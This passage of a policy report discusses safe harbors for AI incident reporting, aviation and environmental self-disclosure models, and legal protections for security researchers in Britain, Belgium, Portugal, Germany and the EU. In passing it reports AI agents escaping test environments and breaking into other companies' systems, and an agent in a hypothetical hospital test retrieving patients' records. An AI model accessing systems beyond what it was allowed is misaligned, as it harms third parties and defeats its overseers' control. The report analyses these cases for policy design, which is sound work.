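The payroll company and the employees can still sue Alder, and the payroll company can ask a court to make Alder hand over its copy of the report. The Illinois attorney general can investigate under the state's consumer and privacy laws. If the FTC goes back on its promise in 2028, Alder will have trouble enforcing it, because such a promise, like the Justice Department's charging policy, usually creates no enforceable right. Courts rarely review an agency's decision not to bring a case, so the payroll company couldn't easily force the FTC to act.

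The FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) are independent agencies whose commissioners vote on whether to bring cases. How far a president can direct them is contested, but the White House can ask them to adopt a policy, and a 2025 executive order requires their heads to coordinate policy with the White House. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson attended the November meeting, according to Emergent. The FTC could announce a lenient policy fairly quickly. The SEC would have a harder time relaxing its four-day disclosure rule, because it would normally have to take public comments before amending it.

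A statute could do more. For example, Congress's 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to CISA bars courts and regulators from receiving covered reports, or voluntary reports of cyber incidents, as evidence. Alder could argue that its report qualifies. The protection also covers drafts and messages Alder wrote solely to prepare the report, but not its server logs or emails in which its engineers discussed the test beforehand. The payroll company could probably build a good case from those logs and emails.

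### GovAI's pilot

GovAI recommends a safe harbor pilot to encourage early, candid reports, as one of seven changes to state and EU reporting rules. The others would also require developers to:

- report near misses, and incidents during training, testing and internal use
- accept independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases
- preserve specified data and make it easier to trace an agent to its developer
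- plan their repairs, with follow-up checks, and share the lessons with other developers

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines a near miss as an event that could have caused harm but didn't. If a lab finds an open internet connection in a test environment before any model uses it, that is a near miss. Under GovAI's rules, the lab might have to report it.

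The other changes would alter the safe harbor's purpose. Under present law, it would mainly persuade labs to report at all, but if reporting were mandatory, it would persuade them to disclose more. A lab can satisfy most reporting duties with a paragraph describing what its agent did. Investigators would learn much more if the lab added that its staff had seen a similar problem two months earlier, but that information would also be the most useful to a plaintiff.

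A pilot makes sense because nobody knows how labs would respond to limits on enforcement. An agency could offer this protection for a year and compare the reports it receives with the incidents that victims, journalists and outside researchers uncover. If outsiders kept finding serious cases that no lab had reported, the offer would not be working well enough.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a 2024 proposal, also suggests liability safe harbors for developers that report. In a separate version that needs no new regulation, developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back gradually if they took part in good faith. A deposit gives a lab something to lose if it stays silent, which a promise of leniency doesn't do by itself. The deposit would have to be very large to matter to a frontier lab, though, and a small developer might not be able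 to afford it.

### How aviation handles voluntary reports

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses whether a regulator or another agency should run an AI incident reporting system. The best-known American reporting system run by an agency other than the regulator is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

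The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA jet approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in much the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the reporting system. It worried that pilots wouldn't confide in an agency that could suspend their licenses, so it asked NASA to collect the reports and remove the names.

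The system protects people in two ways. The FAA may not use a report to NASA in an enforcement action, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still put the violation on the pilot's record, but it will waive the fine or suspension if the pilot meets these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and didn't show that the pilot was unqualified.
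- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have sent NASA more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This is good evidence that people will report mistakes when they trust the recipient, but weaker evidence that the reports prevent crashes. Fatal airline accidents have become much rarer since 1976, but engines, cockpit warnings and training have also improved. NASA cautions that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. Pilots have an especially strong reason to file when they suspect that the FAA noticed their mistake, so the reports overrepresent mistakes that someone else might have caught.

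The system protects individuals, whereas an AI break-in is usually a company's responsibility. The FAA's separate program for airlines has a mixed record. An airline can avoid a fine if it discloses an inadvertent violation before the FAA finds out, stops the violation immediately and agrees on a lasting fix. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. An FAA supervisor accepted the disclosure even though the planes made another 1,451 flights before the airline finished the inspections. Two FAA inspectors objected, and in 2008 the agency proposed a $10.2 million fine. A 2014 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA still didn't make sure airlines identified the root causes of violations they disclosed.

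AI labs would also be much harder to keep anonymous. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a report that 700 agents broke into a company that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI even with every name removed. Labs also have less reason than pilots to be careful without the threat of penalties, because a pilot who makes a serious mistake may die in the crash, while a lab's mistakes mostly hurt strangers.

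The NASA model might suit individual engineers better than labs. An engineer who noticed an open connection in a test environment could tell a neutral body, which could warn other labs without naming the employer. SB 53 already bans retaliation against employees who report catastrophic risks, but one misconfigured test may be too minor to qualify for that protection. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) proposes combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public. A channel for engineers would fit into that scheme.

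### Whether leniency rewards carelessness

If a company can avoid a penalty by reporting an incident, it has less reason to prevent one. Suppose a lab can check a test environment for $10,000, and skipping the check creates a 2 percent chance that a model will break into someone's system. With a $1 million fine, skipping the check costs the lab an average of $20,000 in fines, so it saves money by doing the check. If reporting a break-in promptly cancels the fine, the lab saves $10,000 by skipping the check and reporting any break-in that occurs.

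This objection is weaker because the memorandum cannot stop private suits. If the victim could recover $600,000, skipping the check would still cost the company $12,000 on average. But a victim with purely financial losses may recover nothing, so agencies need conditions that keep careless companies from benefiting.

The Environmental Protection Agency sets such conditions for companies that report their own violations. A company generally has to disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it and correct it within 60. It can't have committed much the same violation at the same site within three years, and the policy excludes violations that cause serious actual harm. The agency can also collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. Under a similar policy, a regulator could collect the $10,000 the lab saved by skipping the check, plus anything it gained by launching its model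 earlier.

An AI policy could similarly exclude companies that act recklessly, conceal problems or fail to fix them. The table applies those exclusions to four known cases and one near miss, assuming that a company must report an incident within 10 days of discovering it and before outsiders reveal it.

| Case | Would the company qualify? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | Probably. It stopped its tests, notified Irregular and the victims within days, and had not known about the open connection |
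| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Doubtful. Hugging Face announced the break-in first, and managers may have known about earlier trouble |
| OpenAI's agent at the Australian portal | No. It waited a month |
| Google's Gemini break-ins | No. It disclosed them after a journalist asked |
| A lab that finds an open connection before any model uses it, closes it and reports it | Yes |

Recklessness is the hardest exclusion to write. If a lab admits that its managers knew about an earlier escape, the admission may be the best evidence that they were reckless. A lab that would lose all protection by admitting this will probably leave it out of its report, and then other labs won't learn that the earlier escape was a warning sign.

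The aviation system offers a partial solution because its rules on using a report are separate from its rules on penalties. An agency could promise never to use a lab's admission but still punish recklessness that it proved from other evidence, such as the lab's emails. The lab would gain little by omitting the warning sign. The agency would need separate investigators for enforcement, or the lab could argue that they had used the report to find the other evidence.

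Concealment is easier to define. An agency could require the lab to keep its logs, correct its report when it learns more, and report every related incident it knows about. Knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is already a crime, even in a voluntary report. The reporting deadline should run from when the lab should have discovered the incident, as NASA's does, because a deadline that starts only at actual discovery gives labs a reason not to look for incidents.

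The Southwest case shows why someone also has to check the repairs. An agency could grant leniency provisionally and confirm it only after an outside tester has tested whether a model can still get out of the repaired environment. It could also require the lab to pay the victim's investigation costs, which would help most where the victim couldn't recover them in court.

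## Researcher protection in Britain and the European Union

Belgium and Portugal protect security researchers in their criminal law, so a court has to apply the protection even if a prosecutor disagrees. An American agency, by contrast, can usually withdraw a promise of leniency, and a company's promise not to sue binds only that company. Britain has promised a law similar to Belgium's and Portugal's but has not yet passed one, and a German bill failed in 2024.

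The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires every member state to name an agency to receive vulnerability reports and mediate between the finder and the system's owner. The directive also encourages member states to shield the finder from prosecution, but EU law leaves that choice to each country.

### Why British law has no defense

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorized access a crime in itself. Computer Weekly's *Computer Misuse Act reform to move forward in National Security Bill* traces the Act to a case in the 1980s, when two hackers got into the late Duke of Edinburgh's electronic mailbox. They were prosecuted under a forgery law, and Britain's highest court cleared them because that law didn't cover what they had done. Parliament responded by creating an offense broad enough to cover almost any intrusion.

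A person commits the basic offense under Britain's Computer Misuse Act by making a computer perform any function in order to reach a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years. Prosecutors don't have to prove damage, financial loss or a bad motive, and the Act has no exception for people who meant to help. NCC Group, a security company that campaigns for reform, complains in *Now is the time to CyberUp* that this blanket ban doesn't separate attackers from professionals acting in the public interest.

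A good motive does little to protect a researcher from conviction. In 2005, a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant, and fined him £400, although he had done no damage. He had donated to a tsunami appeal through a website, begun to suspect that the site was a scam, and typed a few extra characters into the web address to test it.

Prosecutors can decline a case that isn't in the public interest. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* describes a researcher who told a senior police officer about entering a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told the researcher not to worry, because prosecutors would take the public interest into account. This assurance gives researchers even less to rely on than the American charging policy, which at least defines good-faith research in writing.

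### The defense that ministers have proposed

In January 2025 Britain's science minister, Patrick Vallance, rejected a proposed legal defense for security researchers because criminals might use it as a loophole. That December, however, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, "as long as they meet certain safeguards", Computer Weekly reported.

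In February 2026, opposition members of Parliament tried to speed up reform with an amendment that would have required ministers to review the need for a defense within 12 months (TheyWorkForYou, *New Clause 18*, 2026). The sponsors withdrew it after ministers gave assurances, according to *Latest News* from the CyberUp Campaign, the main group lobbying for reform. In May, the government announced that it would put the reform in a new National Security Bill.

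The Record then reported, from several people briefed on the plans, that the defense would come with these conditions:

- It would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems.
- The researcher would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability.
- The researcher would have to do the test personally and could not direct anyone else to do it.
- Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify.

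Officials reportedly said that about 300 people hold the accreditation, or 0.4 percent of the industry's workforce. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, objected that tying protection to credentials would "criminalise the individual, not the act."

The rule about stopping would do the most harm to work with AI. Models produce false alarms, and a researcher who isn't allowed to check whether a flaw is real would have to pass the false alarms on or stay silent. The rule about testing personally is also a problem, because a researcher who uses an AI agent may not be testing personally. The Record found that the plans didn't address this. In Computer Weekly, Sabeen Malik of Rapid7 argued that defenders need to run automated tests that Parliament didn't have in mind in 1990.

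Ministers still worry about that loophole. Industry groups reply that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and report no trouble prosecuting criminals. Most of those countries are poor evidence on this point. The United States and the Netherlands rely on prosecutors' discretion, which a criminal can't invoke in court, and Germany has no exemption. Belgium is the useful comparison because a defendant there can raise the exemption at trial.

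A narrower defense could also exclude criminals without requiring researchers to be accredited. CyberUp proposes that a court consider whether the likely benefits outweighed the harms, whether the person took reasonable steps to limit the risk, and whether they were competent and acted in good faith. A talented student could meet this test, but she could use the defense only after the police had charged her.

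The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal, so the reported conditions may change. After the May announcement, CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* still called the National Security Bill "forthcoming". Britain changed prime ministers in July, and the new one moved cybersecurity policy to another department, according to SC Media UK's *How The UK's Recent Cabinet Changes Could Impact Cybersecurity*. Jarvis was still security minister in October. That month, the AI minister announced a series of security plans, including amendments to a separate bill on cyber resilience, but *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) lists no defense for researchers among them.

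The same reform would create Cybercrime Risk Orders, which would let authorities restrict what suspected hackers do before there is enough evidence to prosecute. A senior National Crime Agency officer expects the orders in late 2027 or early 2028, according to *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026). No one has published a date for the legal defense for researchers.

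The orders could create a new risk for researchers. Simon Whittaker, a Belfast security consultant, told Computer Weekly that police came to his door after they wrongly linked his research to the WannaCry attack of 2017. A risk order could stop someone in his position from working long before any trial at which a defense would help.

### Belgium and Portugal

Since February 2023, Belgium has let anyone look for vulnerabilities in systems located there without the owner's consent, if they meet certain conditions. A researcher who meets them doesn't commit the Belgian hacking offenses. The original rules required researchers to report as soon as possible. In October 2024, the law implementing NIS2 replaced those rules and set exact deadlines.

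Portugal added an exemption for security researchers to its cybercrime law by decree in December 2025, and it took effect in April 2026. The exemption covers the offenses of illegal access and illegal interception. Cuthbert, whose British conviction still stood, was among the first to publicize the change.

| Condition | Belgium | Portugal |
|---|---|---|
| First report | Within 24 hours of discovery, to the owner and the national cybersecurity agency | Immediately, to the owner, whoever is responsible for any personal data, and the national cybersecurity agency |
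| Full report | Within 72 hours of discovery | No separate deadline |
| Limits on the test | Only what is necessary and proportionate to confirm the flaw and report it | Only what is necessary to find the flaw, with no disruption, phishing, malware or stolen passwords |
| Money | No intent to defraud or harm | No gain beyond normal professional pay |
| Data | No more than the test needs, and data protection law still applies | No unlawful use of personal data; the researcher keeps the data confidential and deletes it within 10 days of the fix |

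Neither Belgium nor Portugal lets a researcher demand money in return for details of a vulnerability. In Belgium, such a demand would suggest an intent to defraud, while accepting a reward the owner had already offered would not. Portugal's rule, as worded, is stricter because it allows only normal professional pay. A salaried tester clearly qualifies, but a freelancer who earns her living from bug bounties would have to argue that a bounty counts as such pay.

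In Belgium, a researcher who publishes without the national agency's consent loses the exemption, even if the system's owner has ignored her for a year. A lab with a policy of publishing after 30 days could therefore have to choose between that policy and Belgian protection, though only for tests on somebody's live systems. Researchers also need a written agreement before testing the systems of certain sensitive bodies, such as the intelligence services.

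No published court decision appears to apply either exemption, and no one appears to have counted the researchers who have relied on one. The lack of cases could mean that the exemptions deter prosecutors from charging researchers, or that few researchers have relied on them. Portugal's exemption is also less than a year old.

### Germany's unfinished reform

German law makes it a crime to gain unauthorized access to specially protected data by overcoming the protection. In 2021 a programmer investigating a fault in software from the company Modern Solution found a password in the program. The password opened a database with the details of hundreds of thousands of shoppers. He reported the problem. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined him €3,000, ruling that the password counted as protection even though anyone with the program could read it.

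In November 2024 Germany's Justice Ministry proposed an exemption under which access would not be "unauthorized" if the person intended to find a security gap and report it to someone who could fix it, and if the access was necessary to find it. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the bill was never passed. In 2025 the next coalition promised legal certainty for security research.

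In August 2026, the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computer science society, was still waiting for legal reform. Its *Zeit zu handeln*, issued that month, calls for changes in the law and better treatment of volunteer researchers. The accompanying white paper, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts* (Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues, 2026), also covers trade secret and copyright law. The 2024 bill would have changed only the criminal code, so a company could still have sued a researcher under trade secret or copyright law.

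### One hospital portal in four countries

Suppose Sofie, a freelance researcher, tells an AI agent to check a hospital's public appointment portal for weak access controls. At 2 a.m. the agent changes a number in a web address and receives another patient's letter. It tries one more number, receives a second letter, and stops. Sofie reads its log at 8 a.m. and writes to the hospital and the national cybersecurity agency by noon, without asking for money.

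| Where she does it | Does the law protect her? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Probably | Sending the full report within 72 hours and publishing only with consent |
| Portugal | Possibly | How she and the AI provider handled the patients' data |
| Germany | No exemption | Whether the agent overcame any protection |
| Britain now | No | Whether prosecutors think a case is in the public interest |
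| Britain under the reported plan | Probably not | Whether a court would treat the agent's requests as scanning |

In Belgium, Sofie's first report meets the 24-hour deadline whether the time runs from the agent's discovery or from her reading of the log. The difference could matter if a researcher leaves an agent running all weekend, so a careful one would count from the agent's discovery. Collecting one extra letter to confirm the flaw is easy to defend as proportionate. If the agent had collected 3,000 letters before Sofie woke up, that would be much harder to defend, even though she never asked for them. She should have told the agent to stop at the first stranger's record and limited how many requests it could send.

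Portugal's data conditions are harder to meet with a hosted AI model. The letters contain health information, and the agent has sent them to the AI provider's servers. A prosecutor could argue that this was an unlawful use of personal data. Sofie also has to delete the data within 10 days of the fix, but she may not control the copies in the provider's logs. Running the model on her own computer would avoid most of these problems. She would also have to explain why she waited from 8 a.m. until noon when she was required to report immediately, although spending four hours checking the log seems reasonable.

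In Germany, the result would depend on the portal's design. If the portal showed a letter to anyone who typed the right number, Sofie could argue that there was no protection to overcome. The Modern Solution case suggests that she would lose that argument if the agent had used a password, even one that was easy to find. German prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim before they can bring this charge, so a case would be unlikely if the hospital were grateful.

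In Britain, Sofie has probably committed the basic offense, because she set out to reach records she knew she wasn't allowed to see. The reported defense wouldn't protect her even if she were British and accredited, because the agent went beyond scanning when it opened a letter, and it sent another request after finding the flaw. In the United States, she would have to rely on the Justice Department's charging policy, and the hospital could still sue her.

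The Belgian and Portuguese exemptions apply to criminal liability, and neither clearly stops a patient from claiming compensation for actual harm. They also don't bind prosecutors in other countries, such as Germany if the portal runs on a server in Frankfurt.

### Outside evaluators under the EU's AI code

None of these laws stops an AI company from closing a researcher's account. The EU addresses that problem in the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign this voluntary code can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most powerful models.

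The chapter gives independent outside evaluators two roles, one of which is to test models before release. A signatory generally has to arrange this testing unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the signatory searched early and found nobody qualified. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience with model evaluations and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect confidential business information.

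After releasing a model, a signatory gives "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version. It also gives some of them access to the version with the fewest safeguards and to the model's written reasoning, where these exist. The signatory chooses the evaluators from those who apply and publishes its selection criteria.

The promise against retaliation covers these evaluators of released models. A signatory may not take "legal or technical retaliation" over their testing or their published findings, so the promise covers suspended accounts as well as lawsuits. Longpre and colleagues had asked for both in 2024. In return, evaluators must meet these conditions:

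- They don't intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission.
- They don't intentionally access or use confidential user data in violation of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, don't spread it, and delete it as soon as the law allows.
- They don't intentionally use their access in ways that seriously endanger public safety.
- They don't use their findings to threaten anyone, though publishing on an agreed schedule doesn't count as a threat.
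- They follow the company's published disclosure procedure.

The company's procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days (about six weeks) unless publishing would materially increase a serious risk or there is a similarly exceptional reason. This limit helps evaluators because several companies' ordinary terms let them block publication of a finding until they consent to it.

The weakness is that the company decides who counts as an evaluator. Owen, the student whose chatbot showed him a stranger's tax return, used an ordinary paid account and would not benefit from this promise. A company could also write criteria that only large institutes can meet. The free access is for studying systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model, so someone who wants to test for racial bias would have trouble getting it.

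Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these terms. That is a notable change for xAI, which promised researchers nothing in its general rules. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese lab was among the original signatories.

If a signatory closed an evaluator's account, the evaluator could complain to the EU's AI Office, which has been able to seek fines under the AI Act since August 2026. But the code doesn't give the evaluator a clear right to sue for the account back, and a company can withdraw its signature. The code's promise is stronger than one on a company's website, because a regulator monitors compliance, but much weaker than the Belgian statute. There appears to be no public case of an evaluator invoking it.

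### The Cyber Resilience Act and the person who reports

Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to report any actively exploited vulnerability in their products to a national agency and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send a warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. This duty is separate from the AI Act's requirement to report serious AI incidents.

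A flaw is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission, so Sofie's test wouldn't count. But suppose a company had sold the hospital the portal's software, and her agent found signs that a thief had used the flaw the week before. Her email to the company could then start its 24-hour deadline. She should expect the authorities to hear about the flaw almost at once, even if she had planned to keep it quiet for 90 days.

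The duty falls on the manufacturer and does little to protect Sofie. The Act lets anyone report a vulnerability voluntarily and provides that reporting alone doesn't increase a person's liability. This protects her when she emails her report, but it doesn't cover the test she ran, and the Act expressly allows for criminal prosecution. From December 2027 manufacturers will also need a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, but the Act doesn't require that policy to include a promise not to sue.
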